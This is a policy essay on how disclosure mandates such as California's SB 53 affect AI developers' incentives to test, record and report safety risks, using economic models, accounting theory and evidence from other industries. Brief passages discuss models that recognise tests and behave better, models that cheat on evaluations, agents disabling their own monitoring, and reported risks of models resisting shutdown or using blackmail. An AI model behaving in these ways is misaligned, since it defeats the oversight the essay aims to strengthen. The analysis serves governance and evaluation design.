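Developers usually have some idea of what a test will find, and this affects who avoids testing. Bar-Gill and Porat give the example of a homeowner who suspects there is water under her house. A surveyor could find out, but if she has to share the report with buyers, she may prefer to skip the survey and sell at the price of an ordinary house. Owners who are confident that their houses are sound may pay for surveys they don't need so that buyers don't suspect them of hiding a problem.

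The AI example can include such suspicions. Suppose that developers' private estimates of the chance that their model is safe are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and that the estimates are right on average. The law requires them to disclose any result. Let t be the estimate below which developers don't test. Their models are safe t/2 of the time on average, so customers pay 100 × t/2 = 50t for an untested one. A developer at the threshold earns 100t − 10 by testing, and must do equally well either way:

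100t − 10 = 50t, so t = 0.2.

Four in five developers now test, compared with none when they had no private suspicions. The fifth that don't test have the most reason to expect bad results. Under a mandate, the number of published tests could therefore be high even though the most worrying models go untested.

A developer has more reason to look for faults it can repair. Suppose it can make an unsafe model safe for 20. In the version where everyone starts with even odds, a developer that tests its model and repairs it if necessary earns 100 − 10 − ½ × 20 = 80 on average, compared with 50 for an untested model. Even under a mandate, testing is more profitable than not testing as long as the repair costs less than 80. The incentive to stay ignorant is therefore strongest for dangers that nobody knows how to fix cheaply, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

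Bar-Gill and Porat also argue that the case for a mandate depends on who can make repairs. If only the buyer can, hiding bad news makes the investigation useless, which favours a mandate. If the seller can make repairs before the sale, the extra testing under voluntary disclosure may do some good. They suggest a compromise in which the seller must reveal what it knows, but only after the contract is signed, which encourages more investigation than ordinary mandatory disclosure. This compromise is hard to defend for frontier models, because the danger to others can begin as soon as the model is in use.

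### What California's law rewards

SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but it doesn't specify how thorough an assessment has to be. A company that spends months studying whether its agents can disable their own monitoring will have to summarise any alarming result, but it would probably have nothing alarming to summarise if it spent only an afternoon on the question.

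The safety framework partly makes up for this, because it must cover how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that promises monthly tests in its framework takes on a duty to run them. But it can weaken the promise later, and the law imposes the strictest duties on the developers that promised most.

A developer can benefit from not having a test result even where disclosure is voluntary. Bar-Gill and Porat observe that a buyer can ask whether the seller investigated and found bad news, and that a legal duty to answer truthfully would turn voluntary disclosure into mandatory disclosure. SB 53 doesn't require developers to answer such questions from customers, but its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to any answer they give. A developer that never ran a test can say so, while one with a bad result has to admit it or refuse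 to answer, and customers may infer from a refusal that the result was bad.

It is hard to tell whether SB 53 has reduced testing, because a test that nobody ran leaves no record. One reason to expect a modest effect is that developers run many evaluations to improve or advertise their models. Another is that Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers that sell models with systemic risk in Europe to evaluate them, regardless of California's law. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The tests most at risk are those that would be disclosed only because of SB 53, particularly tests of models that a company uses internally and hasn't released.

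The paradox also assumes that customers reward good results. Suppose they would pay 85 for an unsafe model because the victims would be other people. A good result then raises the price by at most 15 and comes only half the time, so the expected gain is at most 7.5, less than the test's cost of 10. The developer wouldn't test under either rule, so a duty to disclose wouldn't discourage any commercial testing. This may be roughly true of catastrophic risks, which weakens the case for relying on voluntary disclosure and strengthens the case for requiring tests.

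### Duties to test and detect

Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would not harm testing if governments could perfectly regulate what firms investigate, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one or for how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must check flame resistance for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A rule specifying tests for frontier models would have similar gaps and would go out of date faster.

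The EU avoids some of this by requiring evaluation protocols that reflect the state of the art, without writing particular tests into the Act. This gives developers more room to choose tests that suit them. *Test Design*, a theoretical paper on certification, finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a planner could do better by raising the standard for a pass. In the worked example, a developer might satisfy a duty to test with a superficial check that costs 2 and is passed by every model. Customers who understood this would still pay 50, so the developer would earn 48, more than the 40 it would earn from a real test. So someone with the authority to reject a test has to judge whether it could have found the danger.

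Many dangers appear only when a model is in use, so detecting them is a separate problem from testing. Under SB 53, the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident starts only when the developer discovers it. A company that keeps poor logs of its agents' actions will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report. One solution is to require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Regulators could then ask whether the company recorded what its agents did, whether alerts reached a person, and whether that person had the authority to stop the system, without having to prove what better monitoring would have caught.

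American company law already contains a duty of this sort. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after a listeria outbreak linked to its products killed three people. The complaint supported an inference that the company had no board-level system for monitoring food safety, and the directors' ignorance of the warning signs didn't get the case dismissed. A similar duty for frontier developers would remove much of the advantage of not looking for safety problems. Companies could still write procedures that nobody follows, so a regulator would need to inspect the actual logs and alerts. Developers would also be unsure how much monitoring counts as "reasonable", at least until regulators or courts had decided some cases.

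### Written findings in court

Litigation gives companies another reason not to test for dangers, or at least not to record what they find. Plaintiffs in American civil cases can demand internal documents, and a memo warning that a model could evade monitoring may later help prove that the company knew of the danger. Polinsky and Shavell mention lawsuits over drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco in which nondisclosure was an issue. California's suit against OpenAI accuses the company of acting knowingly, so what its staff wrote at the time could be important evidence. SB 53 exempts reports filed by developers from public-records requests, but plaintiffs can still seek the underlying documents.

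Fear of disclosure can do damage even if a company keeps testing. Staff may describe a problem vaguely, discuss it only in meetings, or send it through lawyers in the hope of keeping it confidential. The engineers who could fix the problem may then never get a clear account of it.

Harsher penalties for withholding information don't reliably solve this. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) found that sellers disclose less often when damages are higher or when they are more likely to be caught. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models companies that face lawsuits for hiding bad news. The threat of litigation leads these companies to announce less good news, though the paper concludes that a stricter legal environment can still be an efficient way to get information to investors. Both papers are about asset sales or financial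 markets, where the people misled can sue for their losses, whereas someone injured by a frontier model may never have read anything the developer published.

Test records can also protect a company, despite lawyers' caution about creating them. Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable company would have done, so failing to run an obvious test can be negligent. A company that tested, found a fault and fixed it needs the record to prove it took care. Records also help under SB 53's rule on false statements, because without them a company would struggle to show that it had reasonable grounds for a mistaken claim.

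This reply is convincing where the company acted on what it found, but much less so where staff identified a danger and managers released the model anyway, because the same record then helps the plaintiff. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, careful firms escape liability because courts set the right standard of care and firms know what it is. Frontier developers have no settled standard to meet. A developer can't be sure that a partial fix will satisfy a court, so it has most to fear from recording a danger it doesn't know how to remove.

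### What mandates did in other industries

American housing law has a gap like the one in the worked example. Sellers and landlords of most homes built before 1978 must disclose any lead paint they know about, but federal disclosure rules don't require them to test for it. An owner who has never tested can truthfully say he knows of none. Buyers get ten days to arrange their own inspection, but a frontier developer's customers have no comparable protection, because thoroughly inspecting a model requires access that only the developer can give.

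The best evidence for mandates comes from industries where the company can't avoid producing the information. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mining companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already public on a government website. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with other mines before and after the change. Citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%.

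Mine operators report injuries themselves, so a fall in injuries alone might mean that they had begun to hide them. Government inspectors issue the citations, so a fall in citations as well makes a real improvement more likely. The study also suggests that disclosure can change conduct without revealing anything new, if it puts the facts in front of investors and executives. But inspectors had visited the mines and recorded what they found. SB 53 has no equivalent inspections, and displaying a developer's own assessments more prominently wouldn't replace them.

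Restaurant hygiene grades were long the standard example of successful disclosure. In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades, based on official inspections, to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California and found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Inspection scores rose, and customers became more responsive to hygiene.

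*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the result with more hospital data and separate records of reported illnesses, and the effect on illness disappeared. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards with or without them. Other counties in the region, which hadn't changed their grading, showed the same apparent benefit. The grades may still have made kitchens cleaner, but they are no longer good evidence that disclosure prevented illness. Evaluations of the AI laws could make the same mistake, because legislators tend to act after a bad year.

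Heart surgery shows how a mandate can change conduct for the worse. From the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for coronary bypass operations by hospital and surgeon. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) reported that the death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. But surgeons can also improve their published death rates by turning away patients who are likely to die, if the adjustment doesn't fully account for how ill those patients are. *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (Schneider and Epstein, 1996) reported that 63% of the surgeons surveyed in Pennsylvania said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of the cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon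 for such patients.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested the overall effect with national data on elderly heart patients from 1987 to 1994. It compared the two states with others, and counted patients who might have needed surgery as well as those who received it, so that surgeons couldn't improve the figures by choosing their patients. The reports helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but also led surgeons and hospitals to select healthier patients. On balance, spending rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest patients, at least in the short run.

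The surgeons had to record deaths but could avoid the operations most likely to end in one. Frontier developers have more freedom because they choose the tasks in a test, how long the model gets to work on them and what tools it can use. A regulator that tracks only the published results could see improvement every year while developers move away from the hardest tests.

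## The trade-off between relevance and reliability

A regulator could require only facts that are hard to distort, such as how many tests a developer ran. These facts are easy to check but reveal little about how dangerous a model is. A developer's own estimate of the danger would be far more informative if readers could trust it. The terms relevance and reliability come from accountants, who have argued over the same choice for decades.

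### What the terms mean in accounting

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) is the private body that sets the rules for American companies' financial reports. Its *Qualitative Characteristics of Accounting Information* (1980) named relevance and reliability as the two primary qualities of useful information. Information is relevant if it arrives in time and can affect a decision, either by helping readers predict something or by confirming or correcting their expectations. Information is reliable if it faithfully represents what it claims to represent, and if independent people using the same method would get much the same answer. It must also be neutral, meaning that nobody selected it to produce a particular result.

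FASB illustrates the difference with a medicine. It calls a drug reliable if the bottle contains what the label lists, and treats whether the drug cures the patient as a question of relevance. A transparency report could likewise list a developer's tests accurately and still leave readers with no idea whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

Relevance and reliability conflict because the most useful facts are often estimates. A company that bought an office block in 1990 can prove what it paid by producing the contract. Investors would rather know what the building is worth today, but honest valuers will disagree about that. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) accepted that accountants may have to give up some relevance for reliability, or the reverse, but never all of either. It also warned that putting reliability first could fill audited accounts with "highly reliable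 but largely irrelevant" information. California's rule that developers publish a model's release date and supported languages has much the same weakness, because those facts are easy to verify but of little use in judging the model's safety.

Checking a report improves some kinds of reliability more than others. FASB distinguishes bias in the person who measures from bias in the method. If several people repeat a measurement, a careless or dishonest result will stand out, but a fault in the method will recur every time. FASB gives the example of a spelling test read aloud. Some good spellers fail because they can't hear the words, and marking their papers again won't reveal the reason. Similarly, a model can fail a test of biological knowledge because the testers gave it poor tools, and a second marker would confirm the low score.

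In 2010 FASB and its international counterpart, the International Accounting Standards Board, replaced "reliability" with "faithful representation" and made verifiability desirable rather than essential. Under the amended text, FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018), a perfectly faithful report would be complete, neutral and free from error. An estimate can be faithful even if it proves inaccurate, as long as the company labels it as an estimate, explains its limits and makes no mistakes in choosing and applying the method.

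FASB gave two reasons for the change. First, some people took "reliability" to mean that a figure could be checked, while others took it to mean that the figure was precise. Second, requiring figures to be verifiable could exclude forward-looking estimates that investors need, such as expected cash flows. FASB says companies would normally need to disclose the assumptions and methods behind such estimates so that readers can decide whether to use them.

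Pelger and Erb, in *A Study of the Replacement of “Reliability” by “Faithful Representation”*, present the change as more than a clarification. In their account, which draws on the boards' documents and interviews with people involved, "reliability" was a compromise in 1980 between practitioners who wanted evidence for every figure and academics who wanted accounts to reflect current values. Sceptics later cited reliability to argue against current values, and the new term partly removed that obstacle. Many people wrote to the boards to object, partly because they found "faithful representation" less clear. Pelger and Erb report no significant increase in the use of current values afterwards, so the practical effect of the change is uncertain.

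The older term, "reliability", suits frontier AI better. Investors can't verify an estimate of next year's profits when they receive it, but they can compare it with the accounts a year later. Readers of a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk may never be able to check it that way, so they have more reason to ask for evidence when it is published. But the argument for the 2010 change also applies to AI, because a law that accepted only verifiable information would exclude most risk forecasts.

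### A simple measure

The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that a reader wants to know a model's risk and has one report, which gives some quantity, such as the number of tests run, with some error. Let r be the correlation between the true quantity and the risk, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. Let λ be the share of the variation in reports, from one developer to another, that isn't error. Errors make the reports vary more without connecting them any more closely to the risk, so the correlation between report and risk is only r√λ. Squaring this gives the share of the reader's uncertainty about the risk that the report removes:

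share removed = r²λ.

Uncertainty here means variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The formula requires the error to be independent of both the risk and the quantity reported. It multiplies relevance (r) by reliability (λ), so a report with zero relevance or zero reliability is useless. The numbers below are invented.

| Report | r | λ | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
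| Count of tests run | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Developer's own risk estimate, unchecked | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| The same estimate after outside checking | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

The count is slightly more useful than the unchecked estimate, but less than half as useful as the checked one. The count and the estimate would be equally useful if checking raised the estimate's λ from 0.15 to just 0.19. Checking the count more carefully would achieve almost nothing, since even a perfect count would remove only 0.16 of the uncertainty. Regulators with few experts should therefore be wary of assigning them to the figures that are easiest to check.

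Readers can also combine reports. If the quantities follow normal distributions and the errors in the reports are unrelated at any given level of risk, reports that each remove a share s of the reader's uncertainty together remove T/(1 + T), where T is the sum of their values of s/(1 − s). The count and the unchecked estimate together remove about 0.24, and the count and the checked estimate about 0.40. A weak report can therefore be worth having alongside a better one, provided that the two don't share the same errors.

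Nobody has measured r or λ for safety disclosures. FASB observed in 1980 that accountants had no points system for choosing between methods and were unlikely to get one soon. When FASB and the international board wrote their later framework, they still hadn't found a way to quantify how faithful a report is. The formula can't rank real disclosures, but it helps identify whether a report's main weakness is its relevance or reliability.

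### When bias grows with the danger

If every developer understated its risk by 10 points, readers who knew this could add 10 and lose nothing. The formula fails when the developers of the most dangerous models understate the most, as in this example:

| True risk | Reported risk | Understatement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 70 | 30 | 40 |
| 90 | 10 | 80 |

The reports remove none of the reader's uncertainty about risk. A developer that reports 10 has a true risk of either 10 or 90, which average 50. The true risks of those that report 30 also average 50, and the one that reports 40 has a true risk of 50. The reader's best guess is therefore 50 whatever the developer reports. A reader who took the figures at face value would do worse, by treating the most dangerous model as one of the two safest. Yet an auditor who repeated each developer's calculation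 by the same method would get the same answer every time and might conclude that λ is 1. Since the reports are meant to give the risk itself, r is also 1, and the formula would then imply that they remove all the uncertainty.

Developers may produce this pattern deliberately, since those with the most dangerous models often have the most to lose from reporting an honest figure. It can also arise when developers are honest, if more dangerous models are better at hiding what they can do.

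### What makes test results unreliable

Even a careful outside tester has to make choices that change the result. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 50% of the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depend on how the testers score cheating, which means passing by exploiting a fault in the test instead of doing the task.

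The way testers score cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. In a hypothetical test, a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take people eight hours. It does the work properly in 40 attempts, cheats in 30 and fails in 30. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40% and the time horizon is below eight hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above eight hours. If the testers exclude the attempts in which it cheated, the rate is 40 of 70, or 57%, which also puts the horizon above eight hours.

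Two laboratories using the same scoring rule could agree closely, so the figure could be verifiable without showing how capable the model is. The best rule depends on the decision. A customer who wants finished work should count cheating as failure. A regulator concerned with what the model might achieve in the wrong hands should look at the higher figures, while one worried about losing control of AI systems may care most about the 30 attempts in which the model cheated. Publishing all three counts would serve each of these readers and take almost no extra work. FASB similarly says of accounts that a range can sometimes convey an estimate more reliably than a single figure.

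Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result. Suppose that model A would misbehave in 10% of real situations and model B in 20%. Model A recognises a tenth of its tests and behaves well in those, so testers see it misbehave 9% of the time. Model B recognises nine-tenths of its tests, so they see it misbehave only 2% of the time. Model B therefore appears to misbehave less than a quarter as often as model A, although it would misbehave twice as often in real situations. Running more tests would make the 2% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 20%.

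Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised the test, although a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Records of the model's behaviour in real use are a better check, because they don't depend on how realistic the test is. If monitors find misbehaviour in 15% of a sample of model B's real work, readers know that the 2% result is far too low, even if the monitors missed some cases. A developer that publishes a low rate of misbehaviour should therefore also publish how it checked whether the model recognised the test and how the result compares with its records of real use.

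Published safety claims often leave out the details readers need to spot such problems. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face with publicly available weights. All but two had a model card, and 376 had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often gave general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without explaining how anyone had tested it or where it had failed, which makes these claims hard to reproduce. The sample was selected by popularity and much of it isn't frontier models, so it is only indirect evidence about the companies that SB 53 covers.

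The study's own methods also show the trade-off. To compare how thoroughly developers document safety, Chae and colleagues counted safety-related keywords in model cards. Anyone can repeat that count, but a card can mention biological weapons many times without describing a single test. They found almost no relationship between the number of keywords and a model's popularity. This suggests that users aren't rewarding developers for documenting safety, although they may be responding to quality that a keyword count can't capture.

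### Results before and after safeguards

A developer can test a model before it adds safeguards, when the model will attempt harmful tasks, or afterwards, when refusals and filters should stop it. The two results answer different questions, and either one alone can mislead, as three invented models show:

| Model | Harmful tasks completed before safeguards | Harmful tasks completed after safeguards |
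|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 5% |
| B | 6% | 5% |
| C | 70% | 40% |

Readers who see only the results after safeguards can't distinguish model A from model B. Model B is safe mainly because it lacks the ability to do harm, while model A has that ability and depends on its safeguards. If one attacker in ten can fully bypass the safeguards, attackers will succeed with model A in 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 70% = 11.5% of attempts, compared with 5.1% for model B. A thief who copied model A's weights could remove the safeguards and succeed 70% of the time. Readers who see only the results before safeguards can't distinguish model A from model C, even though model C would give ordinary users far more help in causing harm.

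The position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* reviewed leading laboratories' disclosures and found that they rarely evaluated models both before and after mitigation, used methods that weren't standardised, and often reported results too vaguely to inform policy. It recommends requiring companies to give both sets of results to approved government bodies. It also calls for standard methods and a minimum of public reporting. Comparing the two sets of results would show how effective the safeguards are, which Wan and colleagues found few companies disclose.

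Reporting test results from both before and after safeguards are added wouldn't make either result reliable. In the tests before safeguards, testers can mistake a refusal for inability if the version they test has already learned to refuse, or they can give the model too little help. A low score after safeguards may only show that the testers didn't try hard to get past them. Outsiders can check part of the result after safeguards by attacking the public product, but they can't check the earlier result without special access from the developer. The earlier result is more relevant to a regulator worried about theft of the model, but it is also harder to verify.

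### Audited facts and voluntary forecasts

A fact of little interest in itself can also make a more relevant disclosure trustworthy. In a 1998 model by the accounting researchers Frank Gigler and Thomas Hemmer, the main purpose of mandatory financial reports is to make voluntary disclosures credible. A manager can announce a profit forecast long before the accounts are ready, and investors can later use the accounts to check whether the forecast was honest. The accounts may contain little news by then, but a manager who expects this check has less reason to exaggerate, so investors can trust the forecast more when it is made.

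Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2010) call this the confirmation hypothesis in *Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure as Complements*. They contrast it with Crawford and Sobel's 1982 result that private information becomes uninformative when nobody can check it, because the person who holds it has no reason to be truthful. Ball and colleagues used companies' spending on audits as a measure of how thoroughly auditors verified the accounts. In the version published in 2012, they found that companies that committed to higher audit fees issued forecasts that were more frequent, specific, timely, accurate and informative to investors.

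The link between better audits and better forecasts is an association, and companies with more demanding investors might pay for both. Additional tests suggest that fear of lawsuits doesn't explain it. The collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 offers stronger evidence, because it forced the firm's clients to change auditors. *Complementarity between Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure* (Frankel, Kalay and colleagues) found that these companies disclosed more and issued forecasts more often after the change. Better audits are a plausible cause, but Andersen's former clients also had damaged reputations to repair and might have volunteered more information anyway.

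Ball and colleagues warn against extending their results to non-financial disclosures. An earnings forecast can be checked against the same number in the later accounts, but few other disclosures can be tested so directly. This is a serious problem for forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without one is 99% on the developer's figure and 90% on the true figure. Ten years without a catastrophe would be likely either way, so they would reveal little about whether the developer had forecast honestly.

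Forecasts of nearer events are easier to test. A developer could publish the probability that its next model will cross one of its danger thresholds within a year, or the number of times it expects its agents to disable monitoring in the next quarter. An outsider with access to the tests and logs could later check what happened. One way to score a probability is to subtract the outcome from it and square the result, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a model crossed a threshold, a developer that had given this a 10% chance would score (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and one that had given it 70% would score 0.09. Lower scores are better, and over many forecasts a developer gets the lowest average by stating the probabilities it believes.

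Someone other than the forecaster has to measure the outcomes. A developer that runs its own threshold test could make a low forecast come true by testing badly. Auditors have their own incentives, so involving them doesn't guarantee an honest outcome either.

The r²λ formula undervalues audited facts if they make forecasts more honest. In the earlier example, the count of tests removed only 0.15 of the uncertainty. A verified record of incidents might remove no more than that by itself. But if it made the developer's risk estimate honest enough to raise λ from 0.15 to 0.4, the share of uncertainty removed by the estimate would also rise, from 0.12 to 0.32. A legislator who judged the record alone might decide that it wasn't worth requiring. Ball and colleagues similarly conclude that the roles of audited reports and voluntary disclosure in accounting can't be evaluated separately.

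### Gaming and crowding out

The main objection to requiring simple, verifiable facts is that companies will improve the figure without reducing the risk. If regulators judge developers by the number of tests they run, a developer can split one test into ten or add hundreds that every model passes. The number of tests may therefore be informative only while developers aren't rewarded for it. If this gaming reduces the correlation between the count and the risk from 0.4 to 0.1, the count removes only 0.1² × 0.95, or about 1%, of the uncertainty. Its λ is still 0.95, so an auditor would confirm it as readily as before.

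In 1980, FASB considered a related argument from some accountants, who thought neutral reporting was impossible because people change their behaviour when it is measured. FASB replied that scales and speedometers also influence behaviour, and nobody concludes that they should give false readings. The reply is sound, but it doesn't deal with gaming. A driver can't lower the reading on a working speedometer without slowing down, whereas a developer can double its count of tests without making anything safer. Legislators should therefore prefer facts that a company can't easily change except by reducing the danger. The share of an agent's actions that a working monitor covers takes more effort to inflate than a count of tests, although a company could still exploit a loose definition of "covers".

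Better metrics might come from the information that companies already use to run their systems. O'Reilly (2025), in *One Year Later*, points out that the American accountants who standardised financial reporting after the 1929 crash built on practices that businesses had developed over centuries. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 required regular and truthful reports but left the details to the profession. He wants AI companies to agree on operating metrics in a similar way. In a foreword to the essay, his colleagues at the AI Disclosures Project admit that they "didn't get very far initially" in creating a standard language for such a young technology. They have since turned to the logs and dashboards that companies already keep. A company that distorted those figures would mislead its own engineers, which should discourage gaming unless the company keeps a separate set for the regulator.

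Mandates may also crowd out better information. A developer's evaluation team has limited time, and a legal department may treat the required items as the most that the company should publish. The evidence from finance is mixed. In November 2007 the US Securities and Exchange Commission stopped requiring foreign companies that used international accounting rules to reconcile their accounts with American rules. Yu's (2011) doctoral thesis found that these companies then significantly increased their voluntary disclosures in annual reports and earnings announcements. The requirement may have been suppressing voluntary disclosure, or the companies may have been replacing the information investors had lost. The financial crisis was also beginning, which gave investors everywhere more reason to ask questions.

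In the worst case of crowding out, a developer forced to publish its count of tests never publishes its risk estimate. Under the invented figures, readers then learn 0.15. Without the mandate, the developer would publish a checked estimate with probability p, and readers would learn 0.32 × p on average, so the mandate is harmful only if p is above about 0.47. If the estimate would have gone unchecked, the mandate does no harm even when p is 1, because readers learn more from the count alone. The risk of crowding out is therefore greatest for developers that already publish a lot and let outsiders check it. Few companies in the 2025 Index published risk results when they released a model, so most of the industry had little voluntary risk reporting to displace.

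## What managers gain by withholding, softening or rewriting safety information

Managers decide what a developer publishes, and what benefits them may not benefit the company or the public. An executive who owns shares or has promised investors a release date may prefer to describe a danger vaguely rather than precisely. But the same executive often has good reason to publish other safety information, so how each incentive affects disclosure depends on the kind of information.

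### What each incentive rewards

Managers who own shares have the most to lose from specific evidence that their company can't control its models. Suppose a manager owns $20 million of shares in a developer worth $1 trillion, and publishing an alarming test result would lower the share price by 5%. The manager would lose $1 million. If the company hid the result with a false statement, California could fine it up to $1 million, but the manager owns 0.002% of the company and would bear at most $20 of that.

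The manager would also lose the $1 million if the result came out later, unless they had sold their shares first. Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, restricts early sales. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days, and the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% must wait up to 365. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Such restrictions discourage managers from hiding a problem that will surface within months, but not one that may take years to appear.

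Fundraising gives managers a reason to delay bad news until investors have paid. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from six technology companies, but The Tech Portal reports that it has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. A long delay to a release would make those bills harder to pay. Public shareholders have little power over Anthropic's managers, because the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. But the founders' wealth still depends on the share price.

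On the day Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Outsiders could test that promise only if they knew which findings had reached him and what he did about them.

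Competition to release models mainly affects test results and evidence about safeguards. A manager who spends another month testing a model gives rivals a month's advantage, so the easiest tests to cut are slow ones and those that might show the model needs more work. The same manager will gladly publish a result that compares well with a rival's.

Managers can reduce their company's exposure to two kinds of lawsuit by warning of almost every risk in general terms while admitting few specifics. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A published admission could help these plaintiffs, just as an internal memo could. Investors can also sue a company that misled them about its risks. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues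 (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, report that American investors brought 7 class actions in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in part of 2025 over misleading statements about AI.

The prospect of stricter laws makes managers reluctant to report incidents that could prompt them. It may also make managers more willing to publish frightening risk forecasts, if their company wants rules for its rivals and can use the forecasts to argue for them. Managers also gain from loosening their safety frameworks, because SB 53 penalises a large developer for violating its own framework.

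Managers protect their company's reputation by announcing new safety measures and saying little about abandoned ones. But concealment also puts that reputation at risk, particularly if the company has built its brand on safety. Business customers add some pressure to disclose. According to Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*, they now provide most of OpenAI's revenue, and the company has learned that it must build their confidence in its technology. But this gives managers little reason to say more about catastrophic risk.

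Publishing safety research and strong frameworks helps developers recruit researchers who worry about AI, because these researchers can choose between employers. Managers also have a reason to avoid false claims about matters that staff can see for themselves, since disillusioned employees may leave or tell outsiders. But employees who own shares lose money when bad news comes out, so they may prefer silence, as their managers do.

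### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must publish a prospectus describing its business and risks. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had sent a confidential draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It published the document on October 26, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). OpenAI has filed only confidentially (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), so the public can't yet compare the two companies' prospectuses. NPR also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 as "ill-advised" because of concerns about AI safety.

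Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them.

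Anthropic also warned that its models might resist shutdown, use blackmail to stay in operation, or pass hard-to-detect flaws on to their successors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic said it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. The filing also included events that had already happened, such as a Chinese state-sponsored group's use of Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 targets in 2025.

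These warnings are unusually frank, but readers can still learn little from them. The statement that a model might resist shutdown is true whether this happens in one test in ten or one in a million. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks*, complains that the company covered the risks to investors at length but said little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second kind of prospectus to cover those.

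The warnings don't seem to have put investors off. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its announced range of $70 to $78, and they opened at $111.50. Investors may already have known about the dangers, so the price can't show how much the warnings affected demand. Some may even have taken the warnings as evidence of a powerful product. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* notes that Anthropic repeatedly presents the path to success as running through AI's dangers. If broad warnings do little to deter investors, or even help to sell shares, managers' willingness to publish them is weak evidence that they would also publish a specific failure.

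### Four kinds of distortion

Managers can mislead the public without lying. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to distinguish four ways companies can distort evidence of risk.

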